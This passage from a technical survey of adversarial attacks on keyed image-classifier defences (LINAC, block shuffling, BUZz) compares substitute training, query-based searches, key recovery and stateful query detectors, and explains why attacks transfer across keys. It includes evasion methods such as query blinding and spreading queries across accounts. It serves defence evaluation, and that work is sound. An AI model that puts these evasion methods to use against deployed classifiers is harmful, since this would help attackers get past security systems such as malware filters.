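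Rusu and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement when they plotted decision boundaries around five randomly chosen test images. Each plot is a flat slice through the space of possible images. One axis is a perturbation that is adversarial for the L2-trained model, and the other is random noise. LINAC's boundaries looked less smooth than those of the other models and varied with the key. The bypass classifier's boundaries were much smoother, and they were closer to the test image than LINAC's in some places and farther away in others. The plots are consistent with the transfer results, but five images and two directions are too few to measure how often the boundaries disagree.

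As with any substitute, evaluators who run PBA should report the bypass classifier's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under direct attack. Rusu and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy for block shuffling, but the fit almost certainly worked, because the result on the defended model was 0%.

### Work since 2022

Nobody appears to have published an attack on LINAC since the original paper, or a use of PBA against any other keyed defence. LINAC is easy to obtain, and in its code repository, *LINAC*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues invited others to evaluate it. But four years without a published attack are weak evidence of LINAC's strength if few people have tried to attack it.

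The closest later work is *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026). It attacks classifiers that, like LINAC, begin by fitting a small neural network to each image. They classify the image from the fitted network's weights, whereas LINAC uses its activations. The attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights but does not know the starting values for the fit, which LINAC's key determines, among other things. Fitting takes about 5,000 steps, too many to differentiate through in practice, so the attacker trains a fast replacement model that predicts the fitted weights θ directly from the image x.

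One version of the stand-in also learns how the fitted weights respond to small changes in the image, which PBA leaves to chance. Kim and colleagues nudge the fitted weights by Δθ, redraw the image and record how much it has changed, Δx. They then train the stand-in, whose prediction is θ̂, so that

$$\frac{\partial \hat{\theta}}{\partial x}\,\Delta x \approx \Delta\theta$$

The more weight they gave this condition in training, the stronger the attacks became, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

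They measured accuracy on the pipeline with the replacement and on the real pipeline, where they refitted each altered image from the true starting values. The ranges below are percentages across five classifiers.

| Dataset | Stand-in, clean | Stand-in, attacked | Real pipeline, clean | Real pipeline, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75.5–98.4 | 0.0–0.2 | 88.5–99.0 | 21.6–73.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.6–83.8 | 0.1–15.2 | 70.7–84.5 | 58.9–75.7 |
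| CIFAR-10 | 35.1–48.9 | 0.2–0.5 | 36.6–57.8 | 32.7–50.5 |

Attacks on LINAC followed the same pattern, succeeding almost completely against the replacement transform and partially against the real one. Kim and colleagues call testing with the replacement the realistic setting and conclude from it that these classifiers are not robust. That conclusion is too strong for a deployed system, which would run the real transform on whatever image the attacker submits. On CIFAR-10, the attacks lowered the real classifiers' accuracy by about 2 to 13 points.

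Their method would need changes to work on LINAC. The stand-in learns from examples of fitted weights, which an attacker without LINAC's key cannot produce for the defender's transform. He could instead produce examples under his own keys, use them to give the bypass a more realistic starting point, and then finish the fit with PBA on the stolen network, though nobody seems to have tried this.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) studied similar classifiers with no secret. They found them more resistant than ordinary classifiers to gradient-based attacks, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of differentiating through the fit. The resistance was limited against attacks that don't use gradients. They also suspect that the fit removes much of the adversarial noise, because a small network learns broad shapes more easily than fine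 detail. If LINAC's transform does the same, part of its resistance would remain even if the key leaked. Attacking LINAC with the true key, which is public, would test this, but Rusu and colleagues report no such attack.

Shor and colleagues also devised ways to get a gradient through the fit with less computation. In one, the attacker fits the clean image in full once. At each PGD step he starts from that fit, runs a few more fitting steps on the altered image, and differentiates through only those. In another, he runs the whole fit but differentiates only within short segments of it. Both could give own-key copies of LINAC a more usable gradient over their 320 fitting steps.

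The designers of block shuffling applied PBA's lesson about the weights but did not run the attack. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* acknowledges that adaptive attacks can get past the earlier shuffling defence, and it withholds the weights of the first and last layers from the attacker. It reports the earlier defence's robust accuracy on ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, as 66.95% against an attacker who ignores the defence and 10.06% against one who accounts for it. Two months later, MaungMaung and colleagues repeated the 66.95% figure in a comparison table but left the entry for the adaptive attack blank. An owner who copied the weights from the kind of device they had in mind could run PBA even if the key was stored in protected hardware.

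## Learning from the defended model's answers

Parametric bypass approximation requires the stolen weights. A customer of an online service doesn't have them, but if the provider applies the key, he can submit ordinary images and see the defended model's labels or scores. Without knowing or guessing the key, he can then train a substitute to imitate the defended model, or look for adversarial examples directly by trial and error.

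### Letting the defended model label the training set

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, set out the method that later tests of defences have used. Write O(x) for the label that the defended model returns:

$$O(x) = \arg\max_j E(P(x,k))_j$$

The attacker then works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of images, for example 100.
2. Submit each image x and record O(x).
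3. Train a substitute on the images with these labels.
4. Make a new image from each old one by taking a step along the substitute's gradient, and add it to the set.
5. Submit the new images, retrain on the larger set, and repeat.

If S is the substitute's score for the recorded label, the new image in step 4 is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x S_{O(x)}(x)\right)$$

Later tests used λ = 0.1, which changes each pixel value by about 25 on the scale of 0 to 255.

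Against a keyed defence, the new images matter more than the original ones. A trained network usually classifies nearly all its own training images correctly, so its labels for them mostly repeat the published ones and reveal little about the key. The attacker learns more from images near the decision boundary, where the defended model's answer may differ from another model's. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, explain that an attacker can choose inputs to find exactly where the boundary lies, which systematically leads to high transfer between the two models. Unlike an own-key substitute, which learns the same task as the defended model, a substitute trained on these answers also learns that model's particular mistakes.

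Each round doubles the number of images. Starting from 100, the attacker needs 800 queries for three rounds and 102,400 for ten. Papernot and colleagues reduced the ten-round total to 3,600 by letting the set double only three times and then adding 400 images per round. Using fewer queries lowered accuracy somewhat. One substitute's agreement with its target on the MNIST test images fell from 89.28% to 82.90%.

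With 800 queries, researchers fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) reports a rate of 84.24% for the same kind of attack on a third service, MetaMind. These figures show how few queries the method can need, but they don't measure how well it works against a secret transform, because none of these services is known to have used a keyed defence.

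### A test on secret transforms

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tests nine defences against this attack. One of them, BUZz, keeps its image transforms secret. It has two or eight classifiers, each applying a different fixed transform to the image, and rejects the image as adversarial if they don't all agree on a label.

Mahmood and colleagues varied the attacker's share of the training set from 1% to 100%. The attacker discards the published labels, queries the defence for new ones, and runs four rounds of the procedure above. This works out to 400,000 queries for an attacker with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 4,000 for one with 500 images. Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who makes no queries and trains on the published labels.

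The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the momentum iterative method, an attack related to PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next. Each figure under attack is the undefended network's accuracy plus the improvement that Mahmood and colleagues report.

| Attacker | Undefended | BUZz, two classifiers | BUZz, eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 92.8 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
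| No queries, all 50,000 images | 38.4 | 69.9 | 89.2 |
| Labels from queries, 500 images | 79.3 | 89.6 | 99.3 |

An attacker with all the training data but none of the model's answers did far more damage to the undefended network than one with answers and 1% of the data. A gray-box adversary already has the training set, so the most relevant test gives the attacker all the data and the model's answers. In that test, BUZz with eight classifiers scored 66.7 points above the undefended network, which must therefore have scored 33.3% or less.

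BUZz was one of only two defences that gained more than 25 points on CIFAR-10 in that test, but its secret transforms may account for little of the gain. With eight classifiers, it scored 99.3% under attack and 75.7% on clean images. The score under attack can be higher because rejecting an adversarial image counts as a success, while rejecting a clean image lowers accuracy. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of the rejection rule and the secret transforms.

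Rejections also leave the attacker with less training data, because the attacker that Mahmood and colleagues tested discards every rejected image. They leave open whether a substitute model could also learn from rejections, which reveal where the secretly transformed classifiers disagree.

Reporting results as gains over an undefended network can mislead. The gain from BUZz with eight classifiers rises from 20 points against an attacker with 1% of the data to 66.7 against one with all of it, which makes the defence seem to work better against stronger attackers. Most of that rise comes from the undefended network's accuracy, which drops from 79.3% to 33.3% or less. An evaluator should report the defended model's own accuracy at each level of access.

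The substitute was also a small network with four convolutional layers, while the undefended CIFAR-10 network had 56 layers. An attacker who knows the defence's design could use the defended model's architecture, and even start from a substitute trained with their own key and retrain it on that model's answers.

### Learning from scores

An attacker can learn more from a model's scores than from its labels, because almost any change to an image changes the scores, while the label changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary. Suppose a model gives an image 5.0 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog", then 4.6 and 2.5 after an attacker adds a little noise. An attacker who sees the scores learns that this noise moves the image towards "dog", but one who sees only the label, which is still "cat", learns almost nothing.

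Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, built an attack on this. The attacker takes the images he wants to alter, makes several copies of each with different amounts of random noise, and records the defended model's logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. He then trains a substitute to reproduce them by minimising

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(Z_j^{\text{def}}(x_i+r_i) - Z_j^{\text{sub}}(x_i+r_i)\right)^2$$

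Z is a logit, r the noise, N the number of noisy images and K the number of classes. Finally, the attacker runs a Carlini–Wagner attack on the substitute, checking each trial image against the defended model. He doesn't need the training data, and if the defence has no detector, he doesn't need to know anything about it either.

Training the substitute on noisy copies makes it accurate in the region where the attacker will search. In a test on 100 MNIST images and an undefended model, attacks through the substitute needed perturbations with an average L2 length of 1.57 with this training and 3.10 without it. A direct attack using the model's weights needed 1.25.

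Hashemi and colleagues tried the method on four defences that block or distort gradients. None had a secret key, but all posed a similar problem because each included a step the attacker could not usefully differentiate. The table compares the attack with one that used a substitute they trained on labels alone.

| Defence | Success with scores | Success with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification (MNIST, changes up to 0.25 per pixel) | 94% | 47% |
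| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 100%, average L2 length 2.79 | 1% at 8/255, 69% at 64/255 |
| SafetyNet (MNIST) | 98%, average L2 length 3.37 | 0% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | 80% of 15 images, average L2 length 4.00 | 7% at best |

The attack's 100% success rate against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, may not hold at 8/255. That budget limits the L2 length of the change to an image to about 1.74, and the average successful example was well over that limit.

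The comparison also exaggerates the value of scores. For thermometer encoding, the four score-trained substitutes each learned from 80,000 noisy images, for 320,000 queries in total, and checks during the attack could add 1,800 more per image. The label-trained substitute started from 150 images and made at most 9,600 queries over six rounds. The attack then used single-step FGSM without checks. Measuring how much the scores themselves contribute would require a comparison with equal queries and the same final attack.

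Before classifying an image, Defense-GAN replaces it with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that this removes most of the added noise, so the scores barely change and the substitute has little to learn from. LINAC may have some of this protection, because its small network also discards fine detail. Block pixel shuffling should have none, because it preserves the size of every change and passes it on to the classifier.

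An attacker with both the stolen weights and the scores could combine this method with parametric bypass approximation. He would fit the replacement transform h so that E(h(x + r)) reproduces the defended model's scores on noisy images, instead of fitting it to public labels. The bypass classifier would then have to match the defended model near the images under attack, which parametric bypass approximation alone doesn't require. None of the evaluations described so far includes this attack, though it is an obvious one to run against LINAC.

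### Searching without a substitute

The attacker can also leave out the substitute and query the defended model about one image until he finds a change that works. If he sees scores, he can estimate the gradient. He adds small random changes u₁ to uₙ to the image, sees how the loss responds, and averages the changes, giving more weight to those that raised it:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

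Here σ sets the size of the changes. NES, a well-known attack of this kind, uses the estimate in place of the true gradient and otherwise works like PGD.

An attacker who sees only labels can start from a different image that the model already puts in the wrong class and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The Boundary Attack does this by following the decision boundary. It needs no gradient, so it can be used even against a transform like FFX encryption.

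*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) measured how many queries these searches need against a CIFAR-10 classifier with no key. Each attack had to produce a chosen wrong label while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13/255. Using only the classifier's labels, the Boundary Attack and a version of NES both succeeded every time. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries, and NES needed 325,200.

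Kurakin and colleagues note that such a search usually takes much longer per image than using a substitute but avoids having to train one first. On the figures above, the 400,000 queries used for Mahmood and colleagues' largest substitute would be enough for about 27 Boundary Attacks. An attacker would therefore search to alter one road sign but train a substitute to alter thousands of images.

Mahmood and colleagues left these searches out of their evaluation because even slight randomness in a defence can disrupt them. A defence with one fixed key always gives the same answer for the same image, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

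### The concession about gradient-free attacks

MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), who designed block shuffling, reached a similar conclusion in *Ensemble of Key-Based Models*. They concede that key-based defences cannot withstand gradient-free attacks that require no key, and they propose a vote among models with different keys.

The low black-box success rates they reported a year earlier don't contradict this, because their attacker queried the model with his own key. He was therefore searching for changes that fool the network on wrongly scrambled images, and these may not fool it when the images are scrambled correctly. Of his three gradient-free attacks, OnePixel alters a few pixels (ten in their tests), NATTACK searches for a distribution of harmful changes, and SPSA estimates gradients much as NES does.

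The settings allow large search budgets of about 150,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image for NATTACK, 40,000 for OnePixel and at least 25,600 for SPSA. The attacker's problem was that the answers described the wrong function.

The 2020 results for bit flipping support this explanation. The table shows AprilPyone and Kiya's attack success rates next to the model's accuracy under wrong keys from their later paper, all in per cent.

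| Block size | Accuracy under wrong keys | OnePixel | NATTACK | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 18.44 | 10.50 | 0.70 | 10.25 |
| 4 × 4 | 12.67 | 5.30 | 0.20 | 4.29 |
| 8 × 8 | 71.35 | 21.40 | 32.50 | 88.14 |
| 16 × 16 | 88.27 | 27.10 | 71.80 | 98.24 |

With 16 × 16 blocks, the model gives nearly the same answers under a wrong key as under the right one, and SPSA succeeded almost as often as on the undefended network, where its success rate was 100%. With 4 × 4 blocks, answers under a wrong key are close to useless, and SPSA nearly always failed. Access to answers under the correct key should therefore restore most of the attack's effectiveness at any block size.

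### KIDS: recovering the key itself

Answers can also reveal the key. An older example from outside image classification is KIDS, a keyed intrusion detector published in 2010 that looks for unusual network traffic. Its key is a secret set of byte values at which it cuts each message into words, and it flags a message if the words differ from those in its training data. Keeping the cuts secret was meant to prevent an attacker from disguising his traffic.

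Tapiador and colleagues recovered the key of the KIDS detector in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*. The key is a set of byte values at which the detector splits a message into words. In outline, the attacker joins familiar words with one candidate byte and submits the result. If the byte belongs to the key, the detector splits the message there and recognises the words. If not, it finds one long, unfamiliar string, which changes the anomaly score. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible sets, but a byte has only 256 possible values, so testing them one at a time takes a few hundred queries. An attacker who sees only the verdict, "normal" or "anomalous", has to prepare a message close enough to the detector's threshold that a single byte can change the verdict. Tapiador and colleagues found that this also took few queries.

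KIDS failed because each part of the key affects the answer separately, the same property that let hill climbing defeat bit flipping.

### Hiding the scores and limiting queries

A provider can choose to return labels without scores. This blocks stochastic substitute training in its published form, but not label-trained substitutes or the Boundary Attack. NES also remains possible but needs more queries, because the attacker has to estimate the scores. He submits many slightly different versions of an image and estimates each label's score from the share of versions that receive it. In the default settings, this takes 50 queries for each score he could otherwise have read directly.

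A limit on queries helps if it is lower than the attack's cost, but the costs vary enormously:

| Attack | Answers used | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute, Papernot and colleagues | Labels | 800 in total |
| Substitute with all CIFAR-10 training images, Mahmood and colleagues | Labels | 400,000 in total |
| Four substitutes for thermometer encoding, Hashemi and colleagues | Scores | 320,000 in total, plus up to 1,800 per image |
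| Boundary Attack, Chen and colleagues | Labels | 14,720 per image on average |
| NES, Chen and colleagues | Labels | 325,200 per image on average |

An attacker can get around a query limit by spreading his queries over several accounts. He can also avoid most queries by making adversarial examples on a public model, as Rusu and colleagues did against LINAC, and submitting only the finished image, which no query limit would prevent.

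### Detecting suspicious sequences of queries

Chen and colleagues proposed monitoring queries instead of judging each image alone, because an attacker's search submits long runs of nearly identical images. Their detector stores each user's recent queries in compressed form, using a network that places similar-looking images close together. For each new query, it computes the average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries and raises an alarm if the average is too small. They set the threshold so that a random stream of training images would trigger an alarm 0.1% of the time. The provider closes the account after an alarm, so the number of alarms is roughly the number of accounts the attacker has to open.

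The Boundary Attack caused an average of 288 alarms per adversarial example, and NES caused 6,377. Both attacks set off about one alarm every 51 queries, which is nearly the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images for comparison and clears its memory after each alarm.

Chen and colleagues also devised query blinding, a way for the attacker to counter the detector. The attacker rotates, shifts or rescales each image before submitting it, so that successive queries look less alike but usually keep the same label. In their tests, this weakened the attack more than it weakened the detector. NES with random rotation succeeded only 7% of the time and still caused 198 alarms, while the version that rescaled pixel values succeeded 27% of the time and caused 246 alarms.

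However, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, used a detector's rejections to learn how different successive queries had to be to avoid rejection, and adjusted the attack accordingly. Success rates against several detectors of this type rose from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Monitoring is also poorly suited to catching an attacker who trains a substitute, because most of his queries are pictures of different things. In four rounds of the labelling procedure, each original image produces only seven variants, so most of the 50 nearest stored queries would still be unrelated images. The detector would probably detect the repeated checks that Hashemi and colleagues make while altering a single image, but the attacker could omit them and accept a lower success rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that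 their detector cannot detect attacks prepared entirely offline, and suggest combining it with a form of adversarial training. In a keyed defence, that would give up some of the clean accuracy that the key was supposed to preserve.

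## Why some substitutes transfer across keys and others do not

An attacker who trains a substitute under his own key, without the defended model's answers, has to hope that the two models behave alike anyway. Whether they do depends on the function from the original image to the label:

$$F_k(x) = \arg\max_j E_k(P(x,k))_j$$

E_k is the network the defender trained under key k. The attacker changes the image x, so transfer depends only on F, the overall map from x to the label. Two models can have completely different weights and scrambled images and still compute the same F. A new key stops an own-key substitute only if it changes F near the images under attack.

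### A key that cancels

The simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class from the sign of the total. Write the weights as w and the secret permutation as a matrix P. If the classifier learns the same weights in permuted order, its score is

$$(Pw)\cdot(Px) = w^{\top}P^{\top}P\,x = w\cdot x$$

because a permutation matrix times its transpose is the identity. The key has vanished from the score.

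Training does find those permuted weights. Suppose one classifier trains on plain images and another on permuted ones, both by gradient descent from zero. Because all the weights start at zero, the second classifier's weights are the permuted version of the first's. Both then give every image the same score and make the same errors, so the update to the second is the permuted version of the update to the first. The weights therefore still correspond after the update, and the same argument applies at every later step.

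The four-pixel image from earlier is (10, 200, 60, 130), and the weights are (2, −1, 1, 1). A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. The defender's permutation is still (3, 1, 4, 2), and the attacker picks (2, 4, 1, 3) for his substitute. He may change each pixel by up to 8. Using his substitute, he finds that he should raise the second pixel and lower the others, which gives (2, 208, 52, 122).

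| Classifier | Image it receives | Weights | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | (10, 200, 60, 130) | (2, −1, 1, 1) | 10 | −30 |
| Defender's key | (60, 10, 130, 200) | (1, 2, 1, −1) | 10 | −30 |
| Attacker's key | (200, 130, 10, 60) | (−1, 1, 2, 1) | 10 | −30 |

The attack transfers perfectly, although the attacker knows nothing about the defender's key.

Now suppose the attacker instead steals the defender's weights and runs them under his own key. The image scores 410 instead of 10, so the stolen model looks useless without the right key. Its gradient is also wrong. In terms of the original pixels, it is (1, 1, −1, 2) when it should be (2, −1, 1, 1), and following it lowers the true score only from 10 to 2, so the image stays in class A. A defender who tested only wrong keys would conclude that this worthless defence was strong.

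The classifier also cancels bit flipping, which turns a pixel value p into 255 − p, by reversing the sign of each weight at a flipped position and adding 255 times the old weight to its bias.

### First layers that read whole blocks

Real classifiers are not linear, but the argument only needs a linear first layer that reads each block whole. A vision transformer has one. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns the values x_b of each patch into a vector Wx_b + c, using the same W and c for every patch. If the secret blocks fit exactly inside the patches, the same permutation Q applies to every patch, and a transformer with WQᵀ in place of W produces

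$$(WQ^{\top})(Qx_b) + c = Wx_b + c$$

All later layers then receive exactly the same input as they would without a key. For bit flipping, let D be the diagonal matrix with −1 at the flipped positions and 1 elsewhere, and let r be the vector with 1 at the flipped positions and 0 elsewhere. The layer cancels the flip if its weights are WD and its bias is c + 255Wr.

This shows that a keyed transformer can compute the same function as an unkeyed one. For shuffling, training from scratch should also produce such a transformer, because the starting weights are random and reordering the columns of a random matrix gives an equally likely matrix. A transformer trained on shuffled patches is therefore statistically the same as an unkeyed one trained from a different random seed, as long as the defender does any cropping or mirroring before the shuffling. The key then gives no more protection than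 keeping the seed private.

The argument does not apply in three cases. If the blocks are larger than the patches, the shuffle moves values between patches, and the first layer can't undo that. FFX encryption and LINAC are not linear, so no linear layer can undo them. Fine-tuning a public model breaks the symmetry because its starting weights suit unscrambled patches. Training may then produce a different function, though this is not guaranteed.

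### What convolution changes

A convolutional network usually starts by sliding a small filter, for example 3 × 3 pixels, across the image one pixel at a time, with the same weights everywhere. To undo a shuffle, the filter would need different weights for each position in the block, because where a pixel's old neighbours have moved depends on where in the block it was. The first layer therefore can't undo the key's shuffle. Later layers might partly compensate, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

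Clean accuracy is a clue to which case applies. AprilPyone and Kiya's network lost 3.6 points with 4 × 4 shuffling, whereas a network that had absorbed the key would have lost none. If a keyed model is exactly as accurate as an unkeyed one, an evaluator should suspect that it has absorbed the key.

Tanaka and colleagues provide a check on the convolutional case. The table gives percentage attack success rates for transfer between versions of ResNet18. All the keyed versions use 4 × 4 blocks.

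| Source | Target | APGD-CE | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unkeyed | Shuffled | 99.29 | 15.17 |
| Unkeyed | Bit-flipped | 99.22 | 20.42 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled, another key | 25.84 | 15.79 |
| Shuffled | Bit-flipped | 8.37 | 16.02 |
| Shuffled | Unkeyed | 9.70 | 11.66 |

If the key had cancelled, the shuffled network would have been as good a source as the unkeyed one. It was far worse under APGD-CE, so the key does not cancel for this network, as expected.

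But the first row rules out separate weak spots for each key. Suppose examples made on the unkeyed network fool the model on 99.29% of images under one key and on the same share under another. The attack then fails on only 0.71% of images under each key, so for at least 98.58% of images, a single altered version fools both models. Models with different keys therefore share nearly all their vulnerable images, and the attacker using the shuffled substitute mostly failed to find the changes that work on both.

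The Square column suggests that the gradient is the reason. Square doesn't use gradients, and with it the own-key substitute worked slightly better than the unkeyed source. This evidence is only suggestive, because Square's success rates are low throughout, and in AutoAttack it probably stops as soon as an image fools the source.

Tanaka and colleagues encrypted only ResNet18, so their results don't cover keyed transformers. An easy test of the prediction would be to train two transformers from scratch under different keys and two without a key from different seeds, then compare the transfer rates within each pair. If the prediction is correct, the rates should be the same.

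### What predicts transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies three factors that determine how well an attack transfers: the size of the target's input gradient, the alignment between the source's and target's gradients, and the variability of the source's loss.

The first two follow from treating the target's loss as a straight line over short distances. Let g_s and g_t be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss with respect to the image, and θ the angle between them. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε moves the full distance along g_s. The target's loss then rises by about

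$$\epsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

An attack computed directly on the target has an effect of ε‖g_t‖, so cos θ is the fraction of that effect that remains when the attack is computed on a substitute. In the four-pixel example, cos θ was 1 for the own-key substitute and 2/7, or about 0.29, for the stolen weights under the wrong key. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions typically have a cos θ of magnitude about 0.02. Even modest transfer is therefore a sign that two models have a lot in common.

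The straight-line estimate is only as good as the target's loss is smooth. If the target's gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance, the true rise differs from the estimate by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\epsilon^2$$

If the gradients are at right angles, a smooth target is therefore safe from a small step along the source's gradient. But when the target's loss is jagged, β is large and the bound gives almost no guarantee. A defender who reports that the gradients under two keys are unrelated therefore also has to show that the defended model is smooth.

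Smoothness matters in the attacker's model for a different reason. Demontis and colleagues explain that a complex source model can have a loss with many small local peaks, and an example found at one of them may fail even on the same type of classifier trained on different data. A simpler source model has a steadier loss, and its peaks are more likely to exist in other models. They confirmed this on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to deep networks. Complex target models, however, tended to be more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

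This fits Rusu and colleagues' otherwise puzzling finding that attacks on LINAC worked better when built on downloaded, adversarially trained networks than on faithful copies of the defence that used the attacker's own key. Gradients from such copies are hard to use. The fit is loose, however, because neither Rusu and colleagues nor Tanaka and colleagues measured the angle between any substitute's gradient and the defended model's. For block shuffling, an evaluator who holds the key can measure this angle, which needs only one gradient per model and image. The measurement would show whether a substitute failed because the two models respond to different changes in the image or because the attack got stuck.

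Demontis and colleagues also describe a low-compute way to keep the search from getting stuck. They start it both from the original image and from a randomly chosen example of the other class, which they move towards the original until it fits the budget.

### Shared features

Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2019, based on the data. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) summarise it in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, models learn patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can reverse, and different models trained for the same task learn similar patterns. An example would be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. An attacker who reverses this texture fools every model that relies on it.

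A key does not change which patterns in the original images go with which labels. If two networks can still detect the same patterns after scrambling, this account predicts that they will learn them and that attacks will transfer between any two keys. Transfer should drop only when scrambling hides patterns from the network, and it should drop further as more patterns are hidden. Tanaka and colleagues' results for unkeyed sources fit this prediction, since APGD-CE succeeded less often against shuffling in larger blocks.

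It could also explain why transfer was so lopsided. If the shuffled network uses only some of the patterns that the unkeyed network uses, an attack on the unkeyed network disturbs all of them, while an attack on the shuffled network leaves some of the unkeyed network's patterns intact. Poor gradients are a competing explanation, and the existing experiments don't separate the two.

The account does not imply that every adversarial example transfers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made examples that fool one model and deliberately spare another. They maximised the loss of the model under attack minus the loss of the model to be spared:

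$$\lambda_1 L(f_{\text{attack}}, x, y) - \lambda_2 L(f_{\text{spare}}, x, y)$$

On CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks on a ResNet50 also fooled a VGG16 74.78% of the time. With the new objective, this fell to 1.24%, while success on the ResNet50 stayed at 99.55%. The experiment allowed large changes, apparently 32 steps per pixel value instead of the usual 8, which gives an attacker more room to fool the ResNet50 without fooling the VGG16.

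So two models trained on the same data share some weak spots and have others of their own. The two models here differed in architecture, not key, but if keyed models behave the same way, a low transfer rate from a single substitute may only mean that the attack exploited weak spots specific to that substitute. An attacker can avoid those by looking for changes that fool several substitutes at once.

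### When the only secret is the seed

Any substitute trained separately from the target differs from it in more than the key. It starts from different random weights and is usually trained on the data in a different order. Isolating the key's contribution therefore requires knowing how much transfer falls between separately trained models when there is no key. Two recent studies come close to measuring this.

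Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify attachments' file types and send them to the right malware scanner. Google had published the weights, and an attacker who used them succeeded 90% of the time. The researchers then tested retraining the model and keeping the new weights private. An attacker who trained one substitute model himself succeeded 35% of the time. As he trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once, his success rate approached that of an attacker with the deployed weights.

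The attacker trained on similar data rather than the same data, so this is not quite a seed-only test. With identical data, one copy would probably have done somewhat better.

Rusu and colleagues attacked copies of LINAC, made with their own keys, one at a time. A joint attack has to find changes that work against all the copies, and these are more likely to exploit weaknesses the copies share with the target. The joint attack is therefore the stronger test if the copies' gradients are usable.

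Nasr and colleagues also reduced gradient alignment directly, by fine-tuning the public model with a penalty on the similarity between its gradient and the private model's. The public model stayed accurate, but attacks built on it transferred less well. This is better evidence that alignment matters than a correlation would be. However, an attacker who trained further copies with the same penalty recovered much of the lost transferability. Reducing one model's alignment with the target doesn't prevent other models from being aligned with it.

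The second study, *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), considers organisations that fine-tune a public speech recogniser and keep the result private. The public recognisers are Whisper and Wav2Vec2. The defence has no key and trains the private model on adversarial examples, some made on the public model and some made with a mixture of both models' gradients. The study measures the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words spoken, for attackers with increasingly good source models.

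| Where the attacker made the examples | Polish, Whisper | Polish, Wav2Vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper | Portuguese, Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Public model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Defended copy, other training data | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Defended copy, same data, new seed | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The private model itself | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

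The copy that differed only in its seed fell about 8 to 9 points short of the private model, causing 75–80% of the extra errors that full access caused. The copy trained on other data caused 63–71%, so most of what the attacker needs comes from knowing the procedure rather than having the data.

The results of Nafez and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that divergence between training runs limits attacks through substitutes to less than full strength. They report one same-data copy per setting, without error bars. Their copies also started from the same public weights as the target, so the seed affected less than it would in a model trained from scratch. In the Magika study, additional copies closed most of a much larger gap.

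These studies suggest that when an attack on a keyed defence works less well through an own-key substitute than directly, part of the drop would occur with any retrained model. The evaluator can measure that part by training another model with the defender's key and a new seed. If attacks on this model transfer no better than attacks on substitutes with other keys, the key adds no protection beyond that of a private seed. If they transfer much better, the difference is the key's contribution against that attack. Both tests should use several copies and attack them jointly, since using one copy underestimates what the attacker can do.

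### A secret step that did not cancel

Nasr and colleagues added a keyed step after finding that private seeds, architectures and input settings all failed against an attacker who trained enough copies of the model. One of these settings, the choice of which parts of a file the model reads, was in effect a small key because they kept it secret. An attacker who trained up to 2¹² copies with randomly guessed settings raised his success rate above 90%.

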